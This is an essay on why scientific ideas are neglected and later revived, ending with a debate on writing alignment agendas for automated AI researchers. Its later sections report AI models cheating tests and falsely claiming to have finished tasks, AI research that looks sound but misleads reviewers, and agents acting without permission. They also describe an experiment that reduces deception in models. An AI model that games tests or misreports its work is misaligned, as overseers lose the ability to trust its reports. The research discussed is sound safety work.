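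An old proof saves less effort when AI can produce another one cheaply. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent attempted about 39 problems for every one it solved, so if that was the price of each attempt, each solution cost more than $10,000. Searching for an existing proof was probably still the better first step in May 2026, but its advantage shrinks as AI systems solve more of the problems they attempt. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because AI can now do it.

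Old papers remain useful as material for new proofs. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 followed immediately from already published theorems, and GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to three other problems seem to draw on earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. A system that can prove a theorem on its own may still prove it sooner by using a good lemma from a forgotten paper. People also need the old literature to decide who deserves credit, and they will need it more as machines produce more proofs.

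## Why ideas are neglected and what revives them

Many answers to Erdős problems went unused because nobody connected them with the questions. Mendel, Einstein and Gallager had capable readers within a few years, but those readers did little with what they read. A theory of neglect has to explain both situations. The cases also differ in who revived the idea and in how much the old text contributed to the revival.

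| Case | Why people made little use of it | Who revived it | What had changed | Recovery or reinvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel's peas | Readers wanted rules for hybrids in general, and many other crosses did not fit | De Vries, Correns and Tschermak | Botanists had 3:1 ratios from their own crosses | Mostly recovery, though Correns may have reinvented the theory |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen | Nobody had an experiment that could bear on the argument | Bell, and later quantum information researchers | Bell derived a testable limit, and entangled pairs became useful | Recovery |
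| Gallager's codes | Computers were too slow, and then rival methods had taken over | MacKay and Neal, among others | Turbo codes had shown what such decoders could do, and workstations were fast | Reinvention, after which researchers used the old text |
| Pearson's components | Hand calculation was slow, but use was wide long before citations rose | Nobody in particular | More users of the method cited its origin | Hotelling probably reinvented it in 1933 |
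| Hummers's recipe | Few chemists needed graphite oxide | Graphene researchers | Physicists isolated graphene in 2004 | Recovery of a recipe that specialists already used |
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | No paper linked the two literatures | Swanson, then the Albany doctors | Swanson searched across specialties | Swanson worked from the texts; the doctors probably had the idea themselves |
| Answers to Erdős problems | The papers used other terms or did not name the problem | Sawhney, Sellke and others, using language models | Models could search by meaning | Mostly recovery |

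The author's standing made surprisingly little difference. Mendel, a provincial schoolteacher, waited 34 years for his revival, and Einstein waited 29 years for Bell.

Better access would have helped some neglected ideas more than others. Leading botanists had Mendel's paper and engineers had Gallager's, so more copies would have changed little. But Pommerenke's answer to Erdős only had to reach a reader who knew the question.

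The cases also differ in whether the old text contributed to the revival. Tschermak took what theory he had from Mendel, whereas MacKay and Neal had rebuilt Gallager's codes before they found his article. Reinvention is common. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science records thousands of similar discoveries by people working independently.

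### Resistance by scientists

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published an article in *Science* on scientists' resistance to scientific discovery. According to its subtitle, scholars had not scrutinized this resistance as closely as religious and ideological opposition. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004), in the letter *resistance to scientific discovery*, wrote that his interest in the subject went back at least to Barber's article.

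*Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) lists eight causes of resistance and delay that Barber, Merton, Garfield and others proposed. Some involve opposition, such as a conflict with accepted theory, the author's low position in the scientific hierarchy, or the conservatism of institutions. Others, such as an overload of literature, poor writing and too little promotion, could cause a paper to be overlooked even if nobody opposed it.

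The lecture slides *obstructions to new ideas*, which discuss Barber, suggest that scientists settle their view of a field by about age 30 and tend to reject what falls outside it. Einstein's case does not fit this well, since he was 56 in 1935, six years older than Bohr.

Barber's theory best explains the later history of the same case, when prejudice against the subject made it harder for Clauser to find a job, but it explains little of the neglect before Bell.

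Other cases show less opposition. Bayer attacked Mendel in print, but Focke, a much more influential reader, just thought the results resembled earlier ones. Coding theorists held a mistaken belief about the cutoff rate that Gallager had contradicted, a mild form of resistance. Nobody seems to have opposed Hummers's recipe or Pommerenke's counterexample.

### Premature discovery

Gunther Stent's *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) begins with a reader's complaint that his history of molecular genetics had not mentioned Oswald Avery. In 1944 Avery and two colleagues had used an extract from virulent bacteria to make harmless bacteria virulent, and had shown that the active substance was DNA. Stent replied that he should have mentioned this, but that the discovery had little effect on geneticists for years, although they knew about it. In the proceedings of a 1950 symposium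 on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave the discovery more than a passing mention.

Geneticists were uninterested because they believed that DNA repeated its four chemical units in a regular order, which would make it, like starch, too repetitive to carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of the virus's DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Within months geneticists were speculating about a genetic code.

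Avery's finding was premature in Stent's sense because, in 1944, no simple chain of reasoning led from it to what geneticists accepted. Stent's second example is a theory of how gas molecules stick to solid surfaces, which the chemist Michael Polanyi published between 1914 and 1916 with strong experimental support. The theory assumed that the molecules do not affect one another, but chemists had just discovered how important electrical forces are in matter. Leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous. A quantum theory of such forces made Polanyi's theory conceivable in the 1930s, but chemists rediscovered it only in the 1950s.

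The criterion fits fewer of the cases in the table. Stent applies it to Mendel, but it explains only part of that delay, since the revival of 1900 did not depend on the new cell biology. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen needed only a few steps from accepted quantum mechanics, and Gallager started from Shannon's theory. Swanson reached his hypothesis entirely by simple steps from published findings, and a proof that answers an Erdős problem is connected to accepted mathematics by definition.

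Stent anticipated the objection that people call a discovery premature only after it has succeeded, so that the label explains nothing, and he applied his criterion to claims that were unresolved in 1972. Some psychologists, for example, had reported that an untrained animal could acquire a memory from an extract of a trained animal's tissue. Few brain researchers tried to check this, although it would have been enormously important if true. Stent called the claim premature "whether true or false", because nobody could connect it with what was known about the brain. He judged extrasensory perception the same way.

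*Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002) collects responses to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers. It also discusses his suggestion that scientists are right to ignore disconnected hypotheses because false leads would otherwise overwhelm them. This strengthens Stent's answer by giving the criterion a use that does not depend on hindsight, since scientists have to make the judgment before anyone knows whether a hypothesis is correct. Polanyi took the same view of the rejection of his own work. He thought science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted picture, even though this will sometimes lead scientists to dismiss a correct result.

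This answers half of the objection, because people can judge in advance whether a claim is disconnected from accepted knowledge, but not whether it is a discovery. Stent's criterion puts Avery's 1944 finding about DNA in the same class as extrasensory perception in 1972, so it wouldn't help someone decide which neglected claims to pursue.

### Finding the paper

Garfield attributed neglect partly to the difficulty of finding papers. In a 1970 note described in *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*, he asked whether scientists would have ignored Mendel if the Science Citation Index had existed a century earlier. A botanist who looked up Gärtner's book on hybrids in such an index would have found Mendel's paper among the works that cited it.

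That botanist might then have done what Nägeli and Focke did. An index would also have been little use to Swanson, since no citations joined his two literatures. It would have been little use for Erdős Problem 515, whose solution mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and for Problem 339 it would have returned about 700 papers to read. Engineers forgot Tanner's 1981 paper on codes even though the index already existed. Garfield's remedy helps when a citation leads to the right paper and the reader is ready to use it, but few of these cases meet both conditions. He seems to have recognised this, because Miura and colleagues credit him with the view, close to Stent's, that scientists overlook papers that lack links to well-known facts.

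### Ideas that had no use yet

Often people simply had no use for the idea, a simpler explanation that none of these theories emphasizes. It fully explains the neglect of Hummers's recipe and much of the neglect in the Einstein and Gallager cases.

Van Raan provides the best evidence that the same is true more widely. Of the 389 sleeping beauties he found in physics, 53% appeared in journals that the Web of Science assigns to at least one applied field, such as materials science or electrical engineering. In a parallel set of 265 chemistry papers, the share was about 70%. These fields are assigned to the journals, not the individual papers, and van Raan did not compare the percentages with those for ordinary papers.

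Van Raan's next study, *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), allows a partial comparison with other papers. It covered 298 sleeping beauties from 1992–1994 in physics, chemistry and engineering. Electrical engineering made up 11.7% of the sleeping beauties, compared with 7.1% of all papers in those fields. Energy research made up 5.4%, compared with 1.7%, while the shares for applied physics were almost equal, at 7.0% and 6.8%. Sleeping beauties are thus often applied work, but it is uncertain whether they are much more applied than other papers.

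Van Raan also gave a reason for the revival of each of the ten most cited physics papers from 1992 to 1994. Two described flat honeycomb sheets of atoms and became important with graphene. One introduced the quantum random walk, which researchers later wanted for quantum computers. A paper on a possible dark matter particle gained readers as evidence for dark matter accumulated, and one on particles in turbulent air was used in lung research. In nearly every case, something outside the paper had changed. These are van Raan's short judgments, made before he interviewed any of the scientists who cited the papers.

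A pandemic can also revive interest in neglected papers. Miura and colleagues grouped their sleeping beauties by topic, and the largest group, with 158 papers, concerned COVID-19. One of these papers, on how the 2003 SARS virus affects the brains of mice, had 26 citations up to 2019 and soon had 306.

Obscure authors, by contrast, are not especially common among neglected papers. MIT produced 11 of the physics papers van Raan studied and Cambridge eight, more than any other institutions, and the countries of origin roughly matched those of physics papers generally. Some of the papers were rarely cited even though their ideas were not really neglected. Two were the second and third in a series of three articles on colliding black holes, and van Raan suspects that physicists cited only the first.

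Inventors sometimes use a paper while scientists are still ignoring it. Patents cite 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics, 23% of those in chemistry and 29% of those in engineering, compared with about 4% of all papers. This comparison is biased in favor of the sleeping beauties, because van Raan selected papers that were eventually well cited, and most papers never are.

Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact*, found 663 medical sleeping beauties that patents had cited. For 313 of them, the first patent citation came during the five-year sleep. They report that such early citations have become much more common since the 1980s. Some of that increase is an artefact of shorter follow-up. They could follow a paper from 1980 for 36 years but one from 2007 for only nine, so any patent citation they found for the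 newer paper had to be early.

### How the chance of awakening changes with time

Van Raan and Winnink searched about 7.2 million medical papers. Between 1980 and 2007, 5,247 papers averaged at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. Another 4,281,407 started the same way but did not reach that level, so about 1.2 in 1,000 little-cited papers were "sleeping beauties" whose citations rose after five years. Including papers that were neglected for any period from five to 20 years roughly doubles the number of sleeping beauties.

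Longer sleeps are much less likely to end. Van Raan and Winnink conclude that doubling the length of a deep sleep reduces the probability of awakening by about an order of magnitude. Their counts support the direction of this effect better than its size:

| Publication years | Woke after 5 years | Woke after 10 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | 291 | 75 | 3.9 |
| 1984–1988 | 477 | 155 | 3.1 |
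| 1989–1993 | 989 | 87 | 11.4 |
| 1994–1998 | 866 | 178 | 4.9 |
| 1998–2002 | 1,568 | 194 | 8.1 |

They suggest that the relationship has become steeper because long sleeps are disappearing. However, ten-year sleepers became more common between the first and last rows, even after allowing for growth in the literature, although five-year sleepers increased faster.

Van Raan's physics counts include the papers that stayed asleep, so they allow a more direct calculation. Of 2,051,175 papers with at most one citation a year for five years, 2,355 woke in the next five, or 1 in 871. Of 1,518,125 papers that had gone ten years at that level, 488 woke, or 1 in 3,111. By this measure, papers that had slept twice as long were a little over a quarter as likely to wake. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover somewhat different publication years.

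In van Raan's patent study, how often a paper was cited during its sleep did not predict its later scientific or technological impact. So among papers that do wake, those that had no citations while asleep do not go on to have noticeably less impact than those that had a few.

### Readers from other fields

Scientists in one field may ignore an idea that people in another could use. Ke and colleagues tested this by assigning each journal to subject categories and counting how many of a paper's citations came from categories other than its own. For about 80% of the thousand papers with the highest beauty coefficients, at least 75% of citations came from other disciplines. That share was typically much smaller for papers with lower coefficients.

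Physicists published three of the top 15 papers, but mostly scientists in other fields made them famous. All three appeared in *Physical Review*, yet they do not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues count only citations from the American Physical Society's journals.

Miura and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing the fields of sleeping beauties and their princes. They took each prince to be the paper most often cited alongside the sleeping beauty, among those published within five years of the awakening. They then used the citation network to sort papers into fields as they stood when the prince was published. The prince and sleeping beauty belonged to the same field in 70.6% of pairs, compared with 61.8% for random citations from the same years. They infer that scientists may have the best chance of finding a sleeping beauty in or near their own field.

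Both findings can be true, because someone close to a paper's field may notice it first and researchers in other fields may then supply most of its citations. The two studies also define fields differently. Miura and colleagues define them by who cites whom, which tends to put a paper and its prince in the same field.

Their method also often picks the wrong prince. When they tested it on pairs from earlier studies, it found 10 of 16 known sleeping beauties but identified the right prince for only four of those 10. Choosing the first paper to cite the sleeping beauty identified the right prince for only two.

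Calculating which paper revived a neglected one can give the wrong answer, as a Nobel Prize case shows. *Storyteller* (Miura and Sakata, 2022) treats a 1974 paper by Osamu Shimomura on a glowing jellyfish protein as the sleeping beauty. Most accounts credit the paper's revival to Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien, who turned the protein into a marker for genetic engineering, but the result of the calculation was another Shimomura paper, from 1979.

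Miura and Sakata examined whether papers that cite both the prince and the sleeping beauty before the awakening help cause it. Such papers made up about a quarter of the sleeping beauty's citations in that period. Later authors who cited these papers were slightly more likely to cite the sleeping beauty too, but there were too few of these authors to explain the sudden rise in citations. Miura and Sakata think the cause is more likely new work that appears at about the time of the awakening.

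In van Raan's view, a single later paper, or "prince", seldom awakens a neglected one on its own. For example, a 1989 physics paper was awakened in 2001, when four papers cited it, and a 1988 paper in 1998, when six did. Authors sometimes help revive their own work. John McDonald proposed a dark matter particle in 1994, and another group's paper drew attention to his work in 2001. He cited his old paper the following year, and in 2007 he put it online with a note pointing out the recent interest.

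Nobody has yet found a way to identify the citation that revives a neglected paper at the time it is made. Miura and colleagues tested whether "princes", the papers that make these citations, cite across unusually rare combinations of fields, and found no significant difference from random citations.

### Late combinations of known papers

A new idea can also come from joining two old papers, as Swanson's did. Zhao and colleagues searched for delays in joining papers by counting how often later papers cited the same two works together. They extracted 940,357,633 pairs of references from 3.4 million articles published in 1985–1995. Of these pairs, 51,613 eventually had at least 100 joint citations, with at least 20 in a single year. Of those, 1,196 (2.3%) had gone at least ten years with no more than two joint citations in any year.

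These pairs involved 1,267 papers. Only 128 of them were sleeping beauties themselves, and 72 had more than 10,000 citations each. In 27 pairs, both papers were sleeping beauties. Most delayed combinations therefore joined papers that would not look neglected from their citation curves. This is good evidence that searches for single sleeping beauties miss many late developments.

The search provides weaker evidence that scientists overlooked 1,196 good ideas. One of the pairs joins two methods in computational chemistry, which people may have cited together only because both became popular. The search also required somebody to have cited the pair together by 1995, so it would have missed combinations that nobody made until later, which were the kind Swanson cared about most.

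### The papers that never woke

These samples include only papers that eventually succeeded, which creates survivorship bias. Studying only successes can reveal what they have in common, but not how many failures share the same features. Perhaps most sleeping beauties appeared in good journals, but so did many papers that nobody ever used.

The bias even affects simple averages. Miura and colleagues found that the prince appeared an average of 27.9 years after the sleeping beauty. When they shortened the period covered by their data in five-year steps, the average fell too, reaching 16.0 years for the shortest period. Because the average was always about half the length of the period, it is very weak evidence of how long neglected ideas usually take to be revived.

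The proportion of little-cited papers that wake is also not the chance that a good neglected idea will revive. Suppose that 0.12% of little-cited papers wake, as in the medical data, and that every one of them contains an important idea. If $q$ is the share of all little-cited papers that contain such an idea, the chance that an important one wakes is

$$\frac{0.12\%}{q}$$

If $q$ is 0.2%, about 60% of the important papers are revived. If $q$ is 5%, only 2.4% are. Nobody knows $q$, because finding it would require experts to judge a large random sample of forgotten papers, and they might miss the same things earlier readers missed. The assumption that every revived paper had been neglected is also wrong, as Pearson's paper shows.

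Historians know of some near misses, such as Grete Hermann's 1935 criticism of von Neumann's proof and Boehm's early work on single carbon layers, because they were investigating related famous successes. The Erdős searches avoid part of this selection bias, since Bloom had listed the questions before anyone looked for the answers. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to 10 of 685 problems, or about 1.5% with failures included. That figure measures how often an open question already has an answer that a model can find, not how likely a forgotten answer is to be matched with the question it solves.

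### Conditions for recovery

Because of this bias, the following conditions describe what recoveries have in common. Meeting them all would not guarantee that anyone recovers a text.

The evidence for these three is good:

- **Someone has a current use for the idea.** Graphene chemists needed Hummers's recipe, and botanists with unexplained ratios needed Mendel's theory. Van Raan's ten physics papers and the COVID-19 cases point the same way.
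- **The finder knows enough to recognise it.** De Vries and Correns had the right data, and MacKay and Neal had practically the same codes. This has a cost, since a person who is that close to an idea may need the old text very little.
- **The finder can get a readable copy.** Every recovery depends on this, so it is close to a truism. Gallager's widely available article shows that it is far from enough.

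These four rest on one or two cases each:

- **Checking the idea is cheap.** This made the Erdős searches practical and let MacKay test long codes on a workstation. But Mendel's offer of a one-summer test did not win Nägeli over.
- **Someone has already written down the questions.** Only the Erdős case supports this.
- **The search can match ideas that use different words.** Language models did this for Erdős problems, and Swanson did it by hand.
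- **Someone has a reason to publicise the old work.** Correns used Mendel to deny de Vries priority, and McDonald promoted his own paper. Both helped the original author get credit, but it is unclear whether either made people use the idea sooner.

Readers from another discipline may also help revive neglected ideas. The citation totals in Ke and colleagues' study support this, but the "princes" (papers that draw attention to neglected ones) in Miura and colleagues' study do not. Neither study shows who first put an old idea to use.

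## The argument for writing down alignment agendas for automated researchers

In the historical cases, a person had to come across the old text and see a use for it. In a short post on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, Vladimir_Nesov considered a case where people could instead instruct a capable AI system to take up a line of research. He argued that if such systems are coming, alignment researchers have reason to work on ideas they have no hope of finishing themselves.

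### From an unfinished agenda to a prompt

The post answers the common worry that slow theoretical work will not have time to matter if AI systems overtake human scientists within a few years, as some researchers expect. The worry applies most to decision theory and to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It applies less to research on controlling language models or understanding their internal workings, because people may be able to use the results soon.

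Nesov replies that people need not finish the slow work. Once AI systems can do alignment research, someone will have to decide what they study, and people can assign only directions that someone has made clear enough. Writing up a direction adds it to the choices. Even a very incomplete agenda could go into a prompt telling an AI to focus on it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment of what deserves attention.

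Nesov also thinks that people can choose research directions and guide automated researchers better when they already understand those directions well. He therefore recommends making as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain, including on theory that would take people decades to make practical. His argument does not depend on having those decades. David Manheim, who agreed with the post, gave the more common defence of slow research, that superintelligence may take a long time even if an early form of general AI arrives soon.

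Describing an idea and developing it are separate recommendations. A researcher who already has an idea can describe it in days or weeks, but developing it may take years. The need for something to put in the AI's prompt is a reason to write the description. Spending years on development makes sense only if one also believes that deeper understanding would make the AI's work much better.

Nesov first made the argument in a comment. A reader replied that, during the critical period, an alternative way of building AI that is almost ready and already has supporters is worth much more than a set of ideas that an AI could elaborate. Nesov answered that AI help could change how ready an alternative is, and that even a fully worked-out idea would need such help before it could replace the largest existing models.

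### How much research AI already leads

The argument assumes that AI systems will soon be able to carry a research direction forward. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives one measure of how close they are. It estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August.

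IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did not reach full autonomy in any of the work, but it collaborated with people or took a larger role in over 90% of the work.

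Claude had led under 1% of the work in February, so its share grew very fast, even if an AI's ratings of its own contribution deserve some suspicion. But the estimate covers all AI research and development, much of which aims to make models more capable. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, as did 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

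An outside assessment also supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Readers cannot check most of the basis for these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

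"Well-specified" is an important qualification, because an unfinished agenda in decision theory is among the least well-specified tasks in research. Anthropic has also tested a small part of research judgment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Somebody had already decided to pursue these projects, so the results provide little evidence about whether Claude would choose the right project.

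Nesov's argument is strongest while AI can carry out research well but chooses directions badly. Until AI can carry out the research, nobody can use the agenda. Once AI also chooses directions well, it may reach the same ideas without the agenda, much as MacKay and Neal independently rediscovered Gallager's codes. Anthropic's figures suggest that the useful period has begun for well-specified work, but it may be short, given the rise from 51% to 64% in five months.

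### Who would give the instruction

In the most popular comment on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that someone has to get the agents to pursue the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company do not respect a research direction, their AI workforce is unlikely to work on it, and the effort of preparing it will probably be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He acknowledged that AI agents might recognise a neglected idea's value themselves and persuade the leaders, or might have enough freedom to pursue it without permission.

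This is a serious problem, especially for unpopular agendas. The argument matters most for agendas that nobody respects, because those that most of the field already respects will have human researchers. But on Jurkovic's account, the agendas that nobody respects are also the least likely to benefit.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no company has a lasting lead, and that if even one keeps selling access to a model near the frontier, researchers outside the companies could prompt it to work on their own agendas, as they already do. In his view, they need the skill to use AI researchers productively.

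Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies have an advantage in computing power. Once AI can automate research, they may devote much more of that power to their own projects than to customers, so outsiders would fall behind. Finishing the alignment work faster would not help if dangerous AI arrived faster still. Wentworth doubted both that every company would keep its models to itself and that alignment research needs much computing. Thane Ruthenis then said public access could end anyway, for instance if models became so useful for cyberattacks that selling them exposed a company to lawsuits. Ruthenis added that if progress sped up enough, being 90 days behind could mean having a far weaker model.

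Who is right depends partly on the kind of agenda. KSL reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. No independent researcher could match that, but a theorist who wants an AI to look for a proof or a counterexample may need only a few good agents for a few days. Wentworth's answer seems good enough for agent foundations as long as companies sell strong models, but it is much less convincing for an agenda that requires training large models in a new way.

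### A tenfold discount

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but estimated that short timelines reduce the usefulness of such work "by probably a factor of 10". He gave no calculation, so the estimate is little more than a strong impression.

His main reason was that, if only months or a few years remain, work on deep theory takes time away from testing existing models and from policy. He also doubted that agent foundations research is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, giving it to automated researchers could entrench bad ideas, and a smaller amount of better guidance, perhaps about research methods, might be preferable. Finally, he suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have spent years on theory would welcome an argument that it still matters.

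Nobody seems to have answered him directly. The suspicion about motives is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. Opportunity cost is a strong objection to spending five more years on a theory, but a weak one to spending two weeks describing it. The objection about bad ideas applies to both, since even a short text can mislead.

Others objected to relying on AI at all. A commenter, Haiku, wrote that the AI would be misaligned and untrustworthy, and that safety research could not outpace capabilities research from an equal start, let alone from behind. Kabir Kumar thought Nesov assumed that powerful AI would have little agency. Another commenter, TAG, replied that current systems have little. If Haiku is right, an agenda is almost worthless, but so is nearly every plan that uses AI to do alignment research.

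The commenter Mis-Understandings argued that a research direction may suit people but not AI. For example, people would not want to give an AI research on how to hide information from AI systems, or work whose results are hard to judge, because they should trust an AI's good faith less than a colleague's. The commenter concluded that the most valuable things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it could ever work.

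### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the objections combine, and nobody has measured any of them for a real agenda.

Suppose a researcher spends two weeks writing up an unpopular idea. For the text to make a difference, five things have to happen.

| Step | Assumed chance, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| An AI or its user finds the text | 90% |
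| Someone chooses to have AI pursue it | 5% |
| The idea is useful | 5% |
| People or AI judge the useful result correctly | 50% |
| AI would not have reached the idea without the text | 30% |

Multiplying these gives

$$0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.00034$$

or about 1 chance in 3,000. Writing the text is worthwhile if success would be worth more than about 3,000 times its cost, which is roughly 114 years of one researcher's time. A real advance in alignment could easily be worth more than that, so even long odds can justify two weeks.

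The chance of being found is already high in this example because language models can match a question to papers that use different terms, as the Erdős searches showed, so raising it further would make little difference. Jurkovic's concern is about the chance of being chosen, in the next row. If a respected sponsor raised that chance from 5% to 50%, the value needed to break even would fall from 114 years to about 11. Charbel-Raphaël's discount, applied to the whole product, would instead raise it from 114 years to about 1,140.

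Five years of development takes 130 times as long as two weeks of writing, so it would have to make success 130 times as likely to give the same return per week. If the extra work affected only the agenda's chances of being chosen and of being useful, both would have to rise from 5% to about 57%. This might happen for an idea that is close to a breakthrough, but it seems unlikely for most agendas. Recording an idea is therefore much easier to justify than continuing to work on it.

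The last row, the chance that the AI would not have reached the idea anyway, is easy to forget. One commenter, avturchin, made the same argument as Nesov for research on ageing, where scientists must follow people or animals for years. An AI can't quickly recreate decades of observations, but it may be able to recreate the reasoning in a written agenda. Giving human ideas to automated researchers in experiments is one way to find out how much that written reasoning adds.

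### Judging work that nobody can test

The calculation so far leaves out the harm from bad ideas that look good. Suppose AI pursues 100 agendas of this kind, of which 5 are useful, and people recognise half of the useful ones but also accept a tenth of the 95 flawed ones. They would accept 2.5 useful agendas and 9.5 flawed ones on average, so only about 21% of the accepted agendas would be useful, because so few were useful to begin with. For half of the accepted agendas to be useful, people would have to accept only 2.6% of the flawed ones instead of 10%.

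How reliably someone can judge research depends on its type. Carlsmith distinguishes work that tries to improve a number, such as a model's test score, from normal science, in which researchers check their ideas with experiments or mathematical proof. When people have to evaluate conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor proof and can only think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future. The category depends only on how people can check the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that others could test.

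Much alignment research is empirical in this sense. For instance, researchers can train a model on insecure code and observe whether its behaviour gets worse in other ways. Defining agency, describing new threats and planning an overall strategy are usually conceptual work, and people have a poor record of settling conceptual disputes. Carlsmith notes that human experts disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. If an AI learns what good research is from most experts' ratings, it will probably learn to reject the unpopular agendas that those experts reject.

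Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic. His plan is to automate empirical alignment research first, then do a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them can find them with AI help. He doubts that building an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts will require major untestable conceptual advances, but he expects that reaching safe superintelligence will require further conceptual work. If he is right, it might be best to set an untestable agenda aside until the tools for judging it have improved, and storing a written copy until then costs almost nothing.

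Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions to pursue. Even if AI agents have no hidden aims, they could produce research that looks convincing, passes human review and leads people to release a dangerous system.

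Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In one example, an agent tests whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model. Current models already overstate their success when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

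In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light, and then gave it up. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake they discover only after releasing a dangerous system.

Shared assumptions are another danger. Suppose ten papers all support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if the errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Copies of the same AI model are likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that nobody may know which ones.

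An unpopular agenda might also be useful in a way that Nesov did not mention. Because it starts from different assumptions, it could show where mainstream research depends on something that might be false. An AI could look for such dependencies even if the agenda's own proposals were hopeless. This would help less if the same model carried out and judged both kinds of research, since its blind spots would affect both.

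The most dangerous way to use AI on an agenda that nobody can test would be to have it pursue the agenda to a conclusion and trust the result. It is safer to have AI look for parts that people can check, such as a theorem, a counterexample or a prediction about how models behave. The writer can make this easier by stating what observation would show that the idea is wrong. Those who know an idea best are well placed to do this, and it may be more useful than writing more theory.

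### AE Studio's search for neglected approaches

People can also revive neglected alignment ideas without waiting for AI. AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people with a team of neuroscientists, began a programme to do this in late 2023. It reasoned that alignment is a young field, and that researchers working on the most popular agendas might all be refining approaches that are not the best available. Trying a varied set of neglected approaches would explore more of the possibilities.

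AE Studio asked the public for plausible but neglected ideas, including from people with no time to pursue them, and offered small prizes for the best. It also considered analysing a large collection of alignment writing to find gaps. This is close to what Nesov later proposed, except that AE Studio's readers would be salaried people, including engineers.

The company listed ten ideas of its own. One was to copy the mechanisms behind human empathy, including self-other overlap. Neuroscientists have found that some of the same brain activity occurs when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. To deceive someone, a system generally has to distinguish its own information and goals from the other person's. Reducing that distinction inside a language model might therefore make it more honest.

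Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio published a test of this in December 2024. They trained a model to make its internal activity more similar across pairs of prompts that were almost the same, except that one referred to the model itself and the other to someone else. In the main test scenario, the model wants to keep an expensive object, and a burglar asks it which of two rooms the object is in. They counted an answer as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the wrong room.

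| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The reductions are large, and the training had little effect on the models' general abilities. But the test is narrow, and many people would think it right to lie to a burglar. The result doesn't show that the method would stop a much more capable model from hiding its aims from its developers.

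The result shows that a small team can turn a neglected approach into an experiment within about a year, but it is weaker evidence for writing agendas down. Self-other overlap was on AE Studio's own list and came from neuroscience its staff already knew, so nobody had to recover it from a forgotten alignment text.

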